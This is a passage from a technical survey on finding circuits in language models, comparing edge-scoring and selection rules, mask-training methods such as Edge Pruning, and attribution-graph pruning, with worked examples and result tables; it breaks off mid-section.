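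To compare circuits made of different parts, MIB counts a node as all its outgoing edges, and a fraction of a node's neurons as the same fraction of those edges. Methods that select whole nodes do badly under this rule because each node uses so many of the allowed edges. EAP-IG did best on average across the benchmark's four models and four tasks. Exact patching of every edge had an excellent CMD of 0.02 on the Mary and John task in GPT-2 small but 0.49 in Qwen-2.5, where EAP-IG scored 0.02. Mueller and colleagues suggest that they may have used too few prompts for exact patching, which is slower, and also mention the weakness of testing edges one at a time.

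MIB avoids choosing a single cut, but its score still depends on how much weight each circuit size gets. Because k is on a linear scale, the circuit with half the model's edges gets 40% of the weight in the sum, while the five sizes up to 2% get 3.4% together. A method could be 0.3 worse in faithfulness at all five of those sizes, and its CMD would be only 0.01 worse. But Hanna and colleagues were looking for circuits with 1–2% of the edges, which are already large for a person to read. CMD therefore mostly measures how well a method ranks edges in circuits too big to interpret.

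*Correcting Gradient-Based Circuit Localization via Interaction-Aware Backpropagation* (2025) raises a different objection to CMD. A method that correctly identifies strong negative edges will include them early, because their absolute scores are high. This lowers the circuit's faithfulness, so the method gets a worse CMD for identifying the edges correctly. The objection is partly fair, but a small circuit with too many negative edges does behave differently from the model. The problem could be the cutting rule, which selects edges by absolute score without checking the balance between positive and negative ones.

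### Better selection from the same scores

In *BlackboxNLP-2025 MIB Shared Task*, Nikankin, Arad and colleagues (2025) kept the EAP-IG scores unchanged and tried to improve the selection of edges. They proposed a filter for inconsistent edges, a minimum share of positive edges, and a replacement for greedy search.

The filter came from an observation about signs. Nikankin and colleagues computed the scores on ten samples of prompts and found that 9.1% of edges in GPT-2 small changed sign between samples on the Mary and John task. In Qwen-2.5, 6.5% did so on multiple-choice questions about the colours of objects. To remove such edges, they used bootstrapping, which means drawing new datasets of the original size from the training prompts with replacement. They drew τ = 10 of these, computed each edge's mean score μ and standard deviation σ across them, and formed the interval

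μ ± 1.96 σ/√τ

The filter keeps an edge only if the whole interval lies beyond a set threshold on the same side of zero as μ.

This filter is more lenient than it looks because it divides the standard deviation across bootstrap samples by √10. That standard deviation already estimates the uncertainty in an edge's score, so the division makes the interval about three times too narrow. For example, an edge with a mean of 0.10 and a standard deviation of 0.12 gets an interval from about 0.03 to 0.17. It passes if the threshold is zero, although its score would be negative in about a fifth of the samples. Drawing more samples would narrow the interval further without adding any information about the edge.

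For a circuit of k edges and a ratio r, the ratio rule controls the balance of signs by first taking the rk edges with the highest positive scores, then filling the remaining places by absolute score. In the small graph above, the top four edges by absolute score already include three positive ones, so a ratio of 0.75 or less selects the same four edges. A ratio of 1 selects the top four by signed score.

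Nikankin and colleagues replaced greedy search with integer linear programming (ILP), a standard method for finding the best set of yes-or-no choices under constraints. The program picks the edges with the highest total score, using at most k edges and requiring every included node except the input and output to have at least one edge in and one edge out. With a limit of four edges in the small graph, it would choose A and B, whose absolute scores total 12, over the greedy choice of A and C, which total 11.5. It includes the weak edge from B to the output because that edge allows it to include the strong edge into B.

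The table shows the results on the validation prompts when each change was made on its own. "Names" is the Mary and John task, "Choice" is the multiple-choice task about colours, and "Science" is a set of easy school science questions.

| Task and model | CMD: greedy | CMD: filter | CMD: ratio | CMD: ILP | CPR: greedy | CPR: filter | CPR: ILP |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.041 | 0.097 | 0.022 | 0.037 | 2.93 | 3.19 | 2.92 |
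| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.025 | 0.285 | 0.022 | 0.024 | 2.26 | 2.62 | 2.19 |
| Names, Gemma-2 | 0.056 | 0.035 | 0.061 | 0.065 | 5.44 | 5.61 | 5.35 |
| Choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.140 | 0.326 | 0.148 | 0.135 | 1.24 | 1.25 | 1.38 |
| Choice, Gemma-2 | 0.123 | 0.091 | 0.106 | 0.125 | 1.82 | 1.91 | 1.82 |
| Science, Gemma-2 | 0.042 | 0.049 | 0.055 | 0.048 | 1.92 | 1.98 | 1.92 |

The filter raised CPR in all six cases but made CMD worse in four, including an elevenfold increase for Qwen-2.5 on the names task. CMD may have worsened because the filter removes edges permanently, so even the largest circuits can't approach the full model, but Nikankin and colleagues don't test this. If this explanation is right, many of the discarded edges were individually uncertain but mattered together, which is the long-tail problem again.

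The ratio rule and ILP each improved CMD in three of six cases. The ratio rule nearly halved CMD for GPT-2, but Nikankin and colleagues had to tune the ratio separately for each task and model. Adding the ratio rule to ILP changed the score only for Gemma-2 on the names and choice tasks.

Nikankin and colleagues used the validation results to choose ILP with the ratio rule for CMD and ILP with the filter for CPR. They then compared both combinations with greedy search on the public test prompts.

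| Task and model | CMD: greedy | CMD: ILP and ratio | CPR: greedy | CPR: ILP and filter |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Names, GPT-2 | 0.0308 | 0.0294 | 2.49 | 2.51 |
| Names, Qwen-2.5 | 0.0374 | 0.0370 | 2.27 | 2.51 |
| Names, Gemma-2 | 0.0658 | 0.0760 | 5.62 | 5.45 |
| Choice, Qwen-2.5 | 0.1846 | 0.1820 | 1.06 | 1.09 |
| Choice, Gemma-2 | 0.0880 | 0.0907 | 1.88 | 1.91 |
| Science, Gemma-2 | 0.0458 | 0.0451 | 1.91 | 1.89 |

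Each combination beat greedy search in four cases out of six. Nikankin and colleagues describe this as an improvement in almost all cases, which somewhat overstates the result. The gains in CMD were between 1% and 5%, and the largest change in either direction was a 16% loss for Gemma-2 on the names task. The only sizeable gain was 11%, in CPR for Qwen-2.5 on the same task. The results have no error bars, and the choice task has just 50 test prompts, so its differences of 1–3% could easily be noise.

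All three changes together did about as well as EAP-IG with ordinary selection on most of the private test sets that Arad and colleagues used. The exception was Llama-3.1 on the choice task, where CMD was 0.45, compared with 0.14 for EAP-IG, and CPR was 1.22, compared with 1.05. The filter produced the same pattern on the validation prompts, though Arad and colleagues don't test the three changes separately. They conclude that the best method depends on the measure.

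In early experiments, ILP was much better than greedy search at maximising the total score, but its circuits were hardly more faithful. Nikankin and colleagues take this as a sign that the scores don't match the true importance of edges. Adding scores is also part of the problem. If two edges are backups for each other, the total counts both in full, although the second adds little once the first is in the circuit. Better optimisation can't fix that, and ILP is slow on large graphs, so greedy search with a tuned ratio looks like the more practical choice for now.

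### How the target changes circuit size

Researchers often ask how many edges a circuit needs to reach a given level of faithfulness, and use the answer as a measure of how complicated a mechanism is. *Representational Simplicity and Circuit Size Dissociate in a Threshold-Dependent Way* (Elimadi, 2026) shows how much such comparisons can depend on the faithfulness level chosen.

Elimadi continued training GPT-2 small on a billion tokens in two ways, ordinary and adversarial. In adversarial training, an attack shifts the token embeddings slightly to raise the model's loss, and the model learns to predict well anyway. Both versions still chose the right name on more than 99% of prompts in the Mary and John task. A sparse autoencoder could describe the adversarially trained model's activations with fewer features, and Elimadi wanted to know whether that model also had smaller circuits.

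One researcher scored the edges with EAP-IG on 200 prompts, kept the top k by absolute score, and measured faithfulness at 16 sizes, from a single edge to the whole graph. He defined circuit size as the smallest of these sizes at which faithfulness reached the target.

| Faithfulness target | Edges, ordinary training | Edges, adversarial training |
|---|---|---|
| 70% | 512 | 1,000 |
| 80% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
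| 85% | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| 90% | 4,000 | 1,000 |
| 95% | 16,000 | 2,000 |

At a faithfulness target of 70%, the ordinary model appears to have a simpler mechanism than the adversarially trained one. At 80% and 85%, the two need about the same number of edges, and at 95% the ordinary model needs eight times as many. Elimadi treats anything below 85% as too unfaithful to count as a circuit. Excluding those results removes the reversal, but the comparison still changes from a tie at 85% to a large gap at 95%. The gap at high targets also appeared in the five other adversarially trained models he tested, and in a pair trained on a different body of text.

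The underlying curves explain why the counts move so much.

| Edges kept | 512 | 1,000 | 2,000 | 4,000 | 8,000 | 16,000 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary training | 0.73 | 0.87 | 0.89 | 0.90 | 0.91 | 0.98 |
| Adversarial training | 0.61 | 0.91 | 0.97 | 0.92 | 0.98 | 0.99 |

The ordinary model's faithfulness curve is nearly flat between 1,000 and 8,000 edges, so raising the target from 87% to 90% quadruples the size of its circuit. The adversarially trained model's curve rises to 97% at 2,000 edges but falls to 92% at 4,000. If we defined circuit size as the number of edges beyond which faithfulness stays above 95%, this model would need 8,000 edges instead of 2,000, and the gap between the two models would shrink from a factor of eight to a factor of two. At the 90% target, the gap is a factor of four under either definition.

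The gaps between the tested sizes add more uncertainty. A recorded size of 16,000 means the curve first reached the target between 8,000 and 16,000, and a recorded size of 2,000 means it did so between 1,000 and 2,000. Even using the first crossing, the true ratio at 95% could be from 4 to 16. Elimadi also ran the search only once per model, on one set of prompts, so we can't estimate how much the curves would change on another set.

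Which model does better over the whole curve also depends on the scale used for the number of edges. Elimadi calculated the area under each curve on a logarithmic scale, which gives small circuits much more weight than MIB does. The ordinary model scored 0.87 and the adversarially trained model 0.60. On MIB's linear scale, the adversarially trained model does better on the same published values, with an area between the curve and 1 of about 0.036, compared with 0.056 for the ordinary model.

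Both curves are below zero for the smallest circuits, meaning those circuits do worse than the fully corrupted model. The ordinary model's 32-edge circuit has a faithfulness of −1.08. Elimadi thinks this probably happens because ranking by absolute score adds negative edges before the positive ones that outweigh them. He did not try signed scores or a ratio rule.

To check whether disconnected edges were affecting his results, he rebuilt the circuits with a greedy search that keeps the graph connected and compared EAP-IG with EAP-GP, another way of scoring edges. EAP-IG remained better on both tasks and both models. On the Mary and John task, greedy search raised the area under EAP-IG's curve by 0.81 and EAP-GP's by 0.48, so disconnected edges were not the reason EAP-GP did worse.

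But the check compared scoring methods, and Elimadi doesn't report the two models' edge counts under greedy search. The improvement of 0.81 is three times the difference in area between the models, so changing the rule for cutting edges might well change the circuit sizes in his main comparison.

### What to report about the cut

Anyone who publishes a circuit should give the faithfulness curve at all tested sizes, including any dips. Readers can't tell from a single figure, such as "1,000 edges at 85%", whether the curve is steep or flat at that point. If it is steep, a few more edges would raise faithfulness considerably, but if it is flat, even a slightly higher target would require a much larger circuit.

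A description of the rule for cutting edges should state whether the rule ranks them by signed or absolute score, whether it keeps the graph connected, and how many edges remain after the clean-up. If the circuit's size is chosen to meet a faithfulness target, the description should also state whether it is the first size to reach the target or the size after which faithfulness stays above it.

Counting the edges that score near the cutoff also helps show how sensitive the circuit is to small errors in the scores. Suppose the cutoff is 0.010 and 400 edges score between 0.009 and 0.011. A 10% error could move almost any of them across the cutoff, so a second sample of prompts might give a noticeably different circuit with much the same faithfulness. If only five edges score in that range, small errors would change the circuit much less. Recomputing the scores on resampled prompts shows how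 wide the range should be for a particular model and task.

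## Learning which parts to keep by training a mask

The cutting rules described so far start from a fixed score for each edge. But how much an edge matters depends on which other edges are in the circuit, as in the min(1, a + b) example, where either input alone is enough. Testing every possible circuit would account for this, but GPT-2 small has 32,491 edges and therefore 2^32,491 possible circuits, a number with almost 10,000 digits.

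Some researchers search this space by gradient descent. They keep the model's weights fixed and give each edge or node a mask, a number that is 1 if the part belongs to the circuit and 0 if it doesn't. They train all the masks together, using a loss that penalises both bad output and large circuits.

### One mask per edge

Bhaskar, Wettig and colleagues (2024), in *Finding Transformer Circuits with Edge Pruning*, train a mask for every edge between heads and MLPs. The loss measures the KL divergence between the predictions of the full model and those of the circuit. If z_ji is the mask on the edge from node j to node i, then node i receives the sum over all earlier nodes j of

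z_ji y_j + (1 − z_ji) ỹ_j

where y_j is the output of j in the circuit and ỹ_j is its output on a corrupted prompt. Hanna and colleagues use the same formula to test a finished circuit. The difference is that z_ji can now be a fraction. A mask of 0.7 passes on 70% of the clean value and 30% of the corrupted one.

An ordinary transformer can't run this formula because its residual stream stores only a running total, and two heads need different totals if one keeps an edge that the other drops. Bhaskar and colleagues therefore store each node's output separately, in what they call a disentangled residual stream, and add up a different mixture for each node that reads from it. This takes considerably more GPU memory.

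The gradient for a mask turns out to be familiar. Differentiating the loss L with respect to z_ji gives

(y_j − ỹ_j) · ∇_i L

where ∇_i L is the gradient with respect to the input of node i. Apart from its sign, this has the same form as the EAP score. EAP computes it once, with every edge in place, while mask training recomputes it at each step with the other edges partly removed.

In the min(1, a + b) example, both masks start at 1 and both gradients are 0, so the penalty on size pushes the masks down. Once their sum drops below 1, the output falls and the gradients push the masks back up. If the masks fall at the same speed, they stop at 0.5 each. The output is still correct, but the masks don't yet define a circuit, because rounding them would either keep both edges or remove both.

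### Getting from fractions to a circuit

A penalty on the sum of the masks can't fix this, since 0.5 and 0.5 add up to the same total as 1 and 0. The L0 norm can, because it counts the edges whose masks aren't zero, which is two in the first solution and one in the second. But a count changes in jumps, so it has no useful gradient.

Bhaskar and colleagues get around this with a relaxed binary variable known as the hard concrete distribution. At each training step they draw a random number u between 0 and 1 for each mask and compute

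s = σ(⅔ log(u/(1 − u)) + log α)

z = min(1, max(0, 1.2s − 0.1))

Here σ is the sigmoid function, which maps any number into the range from 0 to 1, and log α is the quantity that training adjusts. The second line stretches s slightly beyond that range and clips the excess, so any s below 1/12 gives a mask of exactly 0 and any s above 11/12 gives exactly 1. The probability that a mask is nonzero changes smoothly with α, so the expected number of nonzero masks does have a gradient. The noise also pushes training away from masks that are 0 only some of the time. If the masks on a and b were each 0 half the time, both would be 0 in a quarter of the draws, and the output would collapse.

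To control the size of the circuit, Bhaskar and colleagues add the term

λ₁(t − r) + λ₂(t − r)²

where r is the current sparsity, meaning the share of edges removed, and t is a target. Training adjusts λ₁ and λ₂ as well, increasing the pressure while r lags behind t. On GPT-2 small, t rises from 0 to its final value over the first 2,500 of 3,000 steps. Runs tended to settle a little below t, so Bhaskar and colleagues sometimes set it as high as 1.1, which would mean removing 110% of the edges.

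It was hard to reach high sparsity with edge masks alone. Adding a mask to each node, which multiplies the masks of all its outgoing edges, made it possible to remove many edges at once.

Some masks are still fractions when training ends, so Bhaskar and colleagues use a threshold to decide which edges to keep. They set it so that the share of edges kept equals the average of all the masks. If the average is 0.02, they keep the 2% of edges with the largest masks. The threshold usually fell between 0.2 and 0.8. An edge with a mask of 0.3 may therefore be removed from the finished circuit even though it carried 30% of its clean signal throughout the last training steps.

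### What Edge Pruning achieved

Bhaskar and colleagues compared Edge Pruning with ACDC and EAP on GPT-2 small. On a version of the Mary and John task with 30 sentence templates, Edge Pruning's circuit had roughly 400 edges (98.8% removed) and was as faithful as an ACDC circuit with roughly 1,000 (96.8% removed). The advantage was much smaller on a version with one template and on a task about choosing "he" or "she".

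They also measured how the methods perform with more data. The table gives results on the 30-template task at 96.6% sparsity, with each method running on one GPU. Lower KL divergence is better.

| Method | KL, 200 examples | Time | KL, 100,000 examples | Time |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACDC | 0.92 | 5.2 hours | no result | no result |
| EAP | 3.47 | 21 seconds | 3.78 | 3.4 hours |
| Edge Pruning | 0.25 | 46 minutes | 0.20 | 51 minutes |

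Edge Pruning takes hardly any longer with 100,000 examples because the number of training steps stays the same. Bhaskar and colleagues report that choosing randomly between the two names gives a KL divergence of 0.69, so neither ACDC nor EAP produced a usable circuit. They didn't test EAP-IG, which Hanna and colleagues had found to be more faithful than EAP, so Edge Pruning's advantage over the best scoring methods is probably smaller than the one in the table.

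The correct circuit in a real language model isn't known, so Bhaskar and colleagues also tested Edge Pruning on two small transformers that Tracr compiled from short programs. One program computes the proportion of x's seen so far, and the other reverses a list. Edge Pruning recovered both circuits perfectly. The reversal program took some tuning, because it was easy to prune too little or too much until they lengthened the run to 6,000 steps. On a real model, they would have had no known circuit to show which of those runs was right.

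The largest model they tried was CodeLlama-13B, which has 13 billion parameters and 3.87 million edges in its graph. The task was to evaluate expressions such as "(True and False) or True". They extracted one circuit for prompts with an instruction and another for prompts with three solved examples.

| | Edges | Accuracy with instruction | Accuracy with examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Full model | 3,872,820 | 82.00% | 89.25% |
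| Instruction circuit | 1,041 | 79.25% | 74.50% |
| Examples circuit | 1,464 | 75.75% | 87.25% |
| Edges in both circuits | 653 | 72.50% | 68.25% |

Each circuit comes within three points of the model's accuracy on its own type of prompt, but accuracy can understate how much a circuit differs from the model. The instruction circuit gives a different answer from the full model on 10% of prompts, and some of those differences cancel out in the accuracy figure. A thousand edges are also a lot to interpret. Bhaskar and colleagues traced one pair of heads that seems to combine an operator with the values on either side of it, and left the rest for later work.

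Each CodeLlama run took about 35 hours on 32 GPUs. Bhaskar and colleagues suggested using EAP to discard the least promising edges first, and *Discovering Transformer Circuits via a Hybrid Attribution and Pruning Framework* (2025) describes a method that does this. *Multi-Granular Node Pruning for Causal Circuit Discovery* (Haider, Rizwan and colleagues, 2025) describes a method that saves memory by masking nodes instead of edges, from whole layers down to single neurons. It fits Llama-3.1-8B on one 40-gigabyte GPU. On the Mary and John task, node pruning removed more than half of the MLP neurons in GPT-2 small, while Edge Pruning removed none. However, node pruning had a KL divergence of 0.47, compared with 0.17 for Edge Pruning.

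### Pruning the nodes of a weight-sparse model

Gao and colleagues also mask nodes, in models they trained to have mostly zero weights. They give a mask to each neuron, each query, key and value channel, and each channel that an attention or MLP layer reads or writes. The same masks apply to every token of every prompt.

Each mask has a trained parameter τ between −1 and 1. The mask is 1 if τ is positive and 0 otherwise, so each node is either fully in the circuit or fully out of it whenever the model runs. This step function has zero slope everywhere except at the jump, so gradient descent could not train τ directly. Gao and colleagues therefore use a surrogate gradient, running the model with the step function but computing the gradients as if it were a smooth sigmoid. These gradients are inexact but usually point in a useful direction. Clamping τ to its range probably helps too, since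 a node that drops out is never far from the point where it would return.

A removed node takes its average value over the pretraining data. The loss is the task error plus a fixed penalty for each node in the circuit. Gao and colleagues start their search for a good penalty at 0.0001, so removing 100 nodes offsets an increase of 0.01 in task error.

After training, they use bisection to find the number of nodes at which the circuit just reaches a target error, normally 0.15. On these two-answer tasks, an error of 0.15 corresponds to a probability of about 86% for the right answer. The number of nodes found this way sometimes differs a lot from the number at the end of training.

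Gao and colleagues then refit the scale and offset of the circuit's logits, because pruned circuits are often badly calibrated. This can determine whether a circuit passes. Suppose the right answer's logit is 1 higher than the wrong answer's on every prompt. The circuit's error is 0.31, so it fails. Doubling the logits reduces the error to 0.13, and the circuit passes. Gao and colleagues acknowledge that they don't know whether this step is principled.

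The method is also sensitive to its settings, such as the learning rate and the penalty per node. Gao and colleagues retune them for every combination of model and task with an automatic search of 256 pruning runs. The early runs usually gave poor circuits, and the later ones gave much better ones.

Training masks gave much smaller circuits at every target error than keeping the nodes with the highest gradient attribution scores. This is good evidence that selecting nodes jointly is better for finding small circuits, although mask training directly optimises circuit size at a given error. Gao and colleagues also tried pruning with the hard concrete distribution but could not beat their own method.

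They acknowledge that the algorithm often leaves nodes in the circuit that make almost no difference, and they had to remove these by hand to get clean diagrams. They would also prefer to prune edges, but chose nodes because the computation is simpler. This is a small compromise in a weight-sparse model, because few edges connect the remaining nodes. In a dense model, keeping 100 neurons that all read the same 100 channels would mean keeping 10,000 edges.

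### Choices that remain

| | Edge Pruning | Gao and colleagues' algorithm |
|---|---|---|
| Unit | Edges between heads and MLPs | Single neurons and channels |
| Replacement value | Value on a corrupted prompt | Average over pretraining data |
| Masks during training | Random, often fractions | Always 0 or 1 |
| Target | Full model's predictions | Right answer on the task |
| Cost | About 45 minutes on one GPU for GPT-2 small | 256 runs per model and task |
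| Left to the researcher | Corrupted prompts, sparsity target, final threshold | Target error, cost per node, refitting of logits |

The two groups have good reasons for choosing different replacement values. In one of Gao and colleagues' tasks, the model must remember whether a variable in a program is a set or a string. Both prompts in each pair use the same variable name, so a corrupted prompt still supplies the name, and the circuit can leave out the part of the model that copies it. Averages don't supply the name, so the circuit has to include that part. In early experiments, Gao and colleagues got better scores with corrupted prompts but found the circuits less satisfying.

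Haider and colleagues object that replacing removed parts with averages or zeros puts the model in states it doesn't normally reach, where mask training may find a new solution instead of the existing one. Replacement values from corrupted prompts push the model towards a different answer, so the circuit has to contain parts that distinguish the two answers. Gao and colleagues reply to this kind of objection that unfamiliar states should harm performance far more often than they help. That is probably true of a circuit chosen in advance, but it is less reassuring when an optimiser can search hundreds of thousands of combinations for the exceptions.

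Masks also don't show how much each part contributes. *Are formal and functional linguistic mechanisms dissociated in language models?* (2025) favors methods that estimate the effect of every edge. Researchers can use both, and the package *CircuitKIT* (2026) includes a trainable mask alongside EAP and ACDC so that they can compare the resulting circuits.

### Why training can find the wrong circuit

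Suppose five nodes contribute to a model's preference for the right answer. Three add 1 each, node Q adds 5 and node R subtracts 5, so the total is 3. If removed nodes contribute 0, a circuit of the three helpful nodes scores 3, while Q alone scores 5. A loss based on task error and size will favour Q alone, which is smaller and has lower task error, even though R cancels Q's contribution in the full model.

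Matching the full model's predictions helps, because Q alone overshoots. But if Q and R contributed 3 and −3, Q alone would match the total.

Some of the usual checks would miss the problem as well. Bhaskar and colleagues removed single edges from both the model and the circuit, and found that the edges that mattered to the model also mattered to the circuit. Q would pass this check, since removing it from the full model changes the total from 3 to −2. *Functional Faithfulness in the Wild* (Yu, Niu and colleagues, 2024) introduced DiscoGP, a mask-training method whose loss also favors circuits whose removal makes the model perform badly. This loss would favor keeping Q for the same reason.

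In Haider and colleagues' comparison, DiscoGP's circuit did well on the Mary and John task, but its outputs differed greatly from the full model's. It chose the right name 93% of the time with an average logit difference of 8.75, more than twice what Wang and colleagues measured for the full model. Its KL divergence from the full model was 6.69. Edge Pruning's circuit matched the full model much more closely, with a logit difference of 3.62 and a KL divergence of 0.17.

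A large model has far more opportunities for such accidents. A hundred nodes contain about 17 trillion sets of ten. Their total contributions fall within a limited range, so a great many sets must have nearly the same total. In *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026) use this argument to prove that a model can have several faithful circuits with little overlap, assuming that edge contributions roughly add up and that the right answer wins by some margin. They also ran Edge Pruning with a loss based only on the right answer. On the Mary and John task, the circuits had 320 edges on average and were 98.7% accurate, compared with 499 edges and 97.0% for the usual KL loss. These smaller, more accurate circuits agreed much less with one another from run to run than the KL circuits did.

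Normalisation can also let a circuit reach the right answer with too few parts. Before computing logits, a transformer rescales the residual stream to a standard size. Suppose 100 nodes each add 0.1 in the direction of the right answer, for a total of 10, and the whole stream has size 50, so the ratio is 0.2. A circuit with only five of those nodes adds 0.5, but if pruning has also shrunk the stream to 2.5, the ratio is still 0.2, and the circuit gives the same answer despite losing 95% of the weak contributions.

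Drori describes this loophole in *Weight-Sparse Circuits May Be Interpretable Yet Unfaithful*, a post in which he tests Gao and colleagues' algorithm and reports several kinds of unfaithful circuit. When he fixed the rescaling at the full model's values, circuits had to be much larger to reach the same error. Refitting the logits could reopen the loophole, because refitting can also scale up a weak answer.

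A commenter on the post, who had seen similar problems in related work, suggests training against an adversary. The researcher chooses which nodes to keep, and the adversary chooses which of the others to remove to do the most damage. Q alone would fail, because the adversary could leave R in place and bring the total down to 0. The circuit of three helpful nodes would also fail, because R would bring its total down to −2. Those three nodes plus Q would pass, because the worst the adversary could do is leave R in place, which gives the full model's total of 3. The commenter recommends limiting the adversary, because it can also break faithful circuits by exploiting noise.

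## Building and pruning attribution graphs

An attribution graph covers a single prompt, and usually a single predicted token, whereas the methods described so far look for one circuit for a whole task. Its nodes are mostly the learned features active on that prompt, and its edges show how much each one contributes to later features and to the output. With the prompt fixed, a researcher can calculate these contributions exactly, though only inside a modified copy of the model. Even a short prompt can produce millions of edges, so researchers have to prune the graph before they can read it.

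### Replacing the MLP layers

MLP layers make it harder to calculate how much one feature affects another. If a feature in layer 3 affects a feature in layer 9 through the MLP in layer 6, the size of the effect depends on everything else the neurons in layer 6 receive. Sparse autoencoders don't remove this problem, because they leave the MLP in place. *Transcoders Find Interpretable LLM Feature Circuits* (Dunefsky, Chlenski and Nanda, 2024) avoided it by replacing the MLP with a transcoder.

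In the cross-layer transcoders of *Circuit Tracing*, a feature can write to the MLP output of its own layer and every later one. If x^ℓ is the residual stream at layer ℓ, the feature activations a^ℓ and the reconstructed MLP output ŷ^ℓ are

a^ℓ = JumpReLU(W_enc^ℓ x^ℓ)

ŷ^ℓ = Σ W_dec^(k→ℓ) a^k

with k running from 1 to ℓ. JumpReLU sets values below a threshold to zero and leaves the rest unchanged.

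The transcoder's imitation of the MLPs is far from perfect. Ameisen and colleagues' largest transcoder for their 18-layer model has 10 million features and a reconstruction error of about 11.5%. When it replaced all the MLPs at once, the model's top prediction stayed the same on only half of the test prompts. The test was fairly hard because it excluded prompts on which the model was more than 80% confident.

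Ameisen and colleagues therefore correct the replacement model separately for each prompt. At each layer and position they add an error node, a fixed vector equal to the difference between the real MLP output and the transcoder's approximation of it. They also freeze the attention patterns and normalisation denominators at their values from the original run. The corrected model gives exactly the original output on that prompt, but this is no evidence that the features are right, because the error nodes would make up the difference however bad the transcoder was.

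### Calculating the edges

The only nonlinearity left is each feature's own threshold. The edge from a source s to a target t is

A_(s→t) = a_s w_(s→t)

where a_s is the activation of s, and w_(s→t) is the combined strength of all linear paths from s to t, through the residual stream and the frozen attention heads. The part that runs through the residual stream alone is a virtual weight, which is the same on every prompt. Effects that pass through an MLP show up as longer paths through that MLP's features.

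Suppose s has an activation of 2 and its paths to t have a total strength of 0.3. The edge from s to t is then 2 × 0.3 = 0.6. If the other edges into t are 0.5 and −0.2, the total input to t is 0.9, and t is active if its threshold is below 0.9.

EAP also multiplies an activation by a gradient, but its estimates can be wrong because the gradient changes as the activation changes. In an attribution graph, the gradient stays constant because everything that would change it is frozen. *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* (Hanna and Ameisen, 2026) calls the resulting values exact, conditional on the model's attention patterns and normalisation.

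That condition can exclude the interesting part of the computation. Ameisen and colleagues give the prompt "I always loved visiting Aunt Sally. Whenever I was feeling sad, Aunt", which the model completes with "Sally". An attention head finds the name by attending to the word that followed "Aunt" earlier. The graph shows edges from features for "Sally" to the output but doesn't show why the head attended to that word. Ameisen and colleagues found that this made the graph essentially useless on many prompts.

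The number of edges grows quickly with the length of the prompt. The large transcoder for the 18-layer model has 88 active features per token on average, so a 20-token prompt has about 1,760 feature nodes and around 1.5 million possible pairs. One backward pass calculates all the edges into one target, so the compute required grows in proportion to the number of active features.

Researchers can limit computation by capping the number of features they trace. Ameisen and colleagues sometimes start from the output and repeatedly trace back from the most influential features found so far, treating the untraced ones as errors. In *DifFRACT*, Mazur, Konovalova and Alanov (2026) apply the method to image-generating transformers. They allow at most 1,000 backward passes per graph, or about 40 minutes on one GPU, and then merge the nodes for the same feature at different positions. Merging shrinks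 the graph about tenfold but can hide contributions that cancel between positions.

### Ranking nodes by total influence

A feature can matter a great deal through other features even if its direct edge to the output is weak. The pruning method in *Circuit Tracing* therefore adds up the strength of every path from a node to the output. It starts by taking the absolute value of every edge and dividing by the total into each target, so that the shares entering any node sum to 1. If A is the matrix of these shares, with a row for each target and a column for each source, the total influence is

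B = A + A² + A³ + … = (I − A)⁻¹ − I

where I is the identity matrix. A contains direct edges, A² contains paths of two steps, and so on. The strength of a path is the product of its shares. If the graph has several possible output tokens, the method averages a node's influence on them, weighted by their probabilities.

Suppose the output reads three features, f1, f2 and f3, with shares of 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. Feature f2 reads only f3, while f1 and f3 read only the input tokens.

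| Feature | Direct share | Share through f2 | Total influence |
|---|---|---|---|
| f1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.6 |
| f2 | 0.3 | – | 0.3 |
| f3 | 0.1 | 0.3 × 1 = 0.3 | 0.4 |

Feature f3 has the weakest direct edge to the output, but it has more influence than f2 because it supplies everything f2 passes on. A threshold on direct edges would remove f3 first.

The usual cut-offs are 80% of node influence and 98% of edge influence. Ameisen and colleagues chose them by hand to balance coverage against graph size, and call the choice arbitrary. Their published pseudocode sorts the nodes by influence and keeps them while the running total is at most 80%. If we rank only the three features, f1 brings the total to 46% and f3 brings it to 77%, so the rule keeps both. It drops f2, which would take the total past 80%.

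This result is awkward because most of f3's influence passed through f2. Without f2, f3 reaches the output only through its weak direct edge. The method then recalculates the remaining nodes' shares, giving f1 86% and f3 14%. Mazur and colleagues avoid the problem in this case by keeping the smallest set of nodes that reaches 80%, which includes f2. But both rules rank nodes one at a time, so neither guarantees keeping the paths that contribute to a node's score.

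Each edge has its own score, which is its share multiplied by the influence of its target node. With all three features still in the graph, the edge from f3 to f2 scores 1 × 0.3 = 0.3, while f3's direct edge to the output scores 0.1. Edges that feed influential nodes therefore tend to rank higher, even when those nodes are several steps from the output.

Keeping a fixed share of influence also handles a long tail differently from keeping edges above a fixed size. For the earlier unit with three strong inputs and a thousand weak ones, a rule that keeps 80% of the total absolute input has to keep all three strong inputs and 740 of the weak ones. This prevents the tail from being dropped unnoticed, but it leaves too many edges to read.

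### Where influence and importance differ

Influence has no sign, so B counts every path as positive. If a feature raises the output by 0.3 through one path and lowers it by 0.3 through another, its net effect is zero, but it looks important even though removing it might change nothing. When pruning, overestimating a feature's importance is probably the safer mistake, because the researcher can still see the cancelling paths.

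Ameisen and colleagues tested total influence by ablating every feature on 20 prompts. It predicted the change in the model's output better than a feature's direct edge to the output did, and both predicted it better than the feature's activation. For pairs of features, the rank correlation between influence and the effect of ablation was 0.72. This is reasonable support for using influence to decide which features to examine, but it could still be wrong about many individual features and pairs.

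A feature can also influence a token without affecting the choice between that token and another. Hanna and Ameisen studied prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", which Qwen-3 14B, an open language model, continues with "an" because the next word will be "accountant". They measured how much of the influence from input to output passed through features for the planned word. The share was larger when the model correctly chose "an", but it was never large. They think much of the rest passed through features that raise "a" and "an" alike because an article should come next.

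The planning features' small share was still important. When Hanna and Ameisen set these features to zero, the model became less likely to choose "an". Multiplying them by five on prompts where smaller models had failed made the right answer more likely. A graph pruned by influence on "an" alone could drop features like these and keep ones that don't affect the choice. Starting the graph from the difference between the two logits would cancel the influence common to both.

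### Completeness and replacement scores

*Circuit Tracing* uses two scores to measure how much of a graph consists of features instead of errors. The completeness score is the share of the edges into each node that comes from features or input tokens, averaged over all nodes and weighted by their influence. The replacement score is the share of the total influence on the output that comes through whole paths starting at input tokens instead of error nodes.

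We can calculate both in the small example by adding one error node that supplies a quarter of f1's input. Tokens supply the rest, and everything else stays the same.

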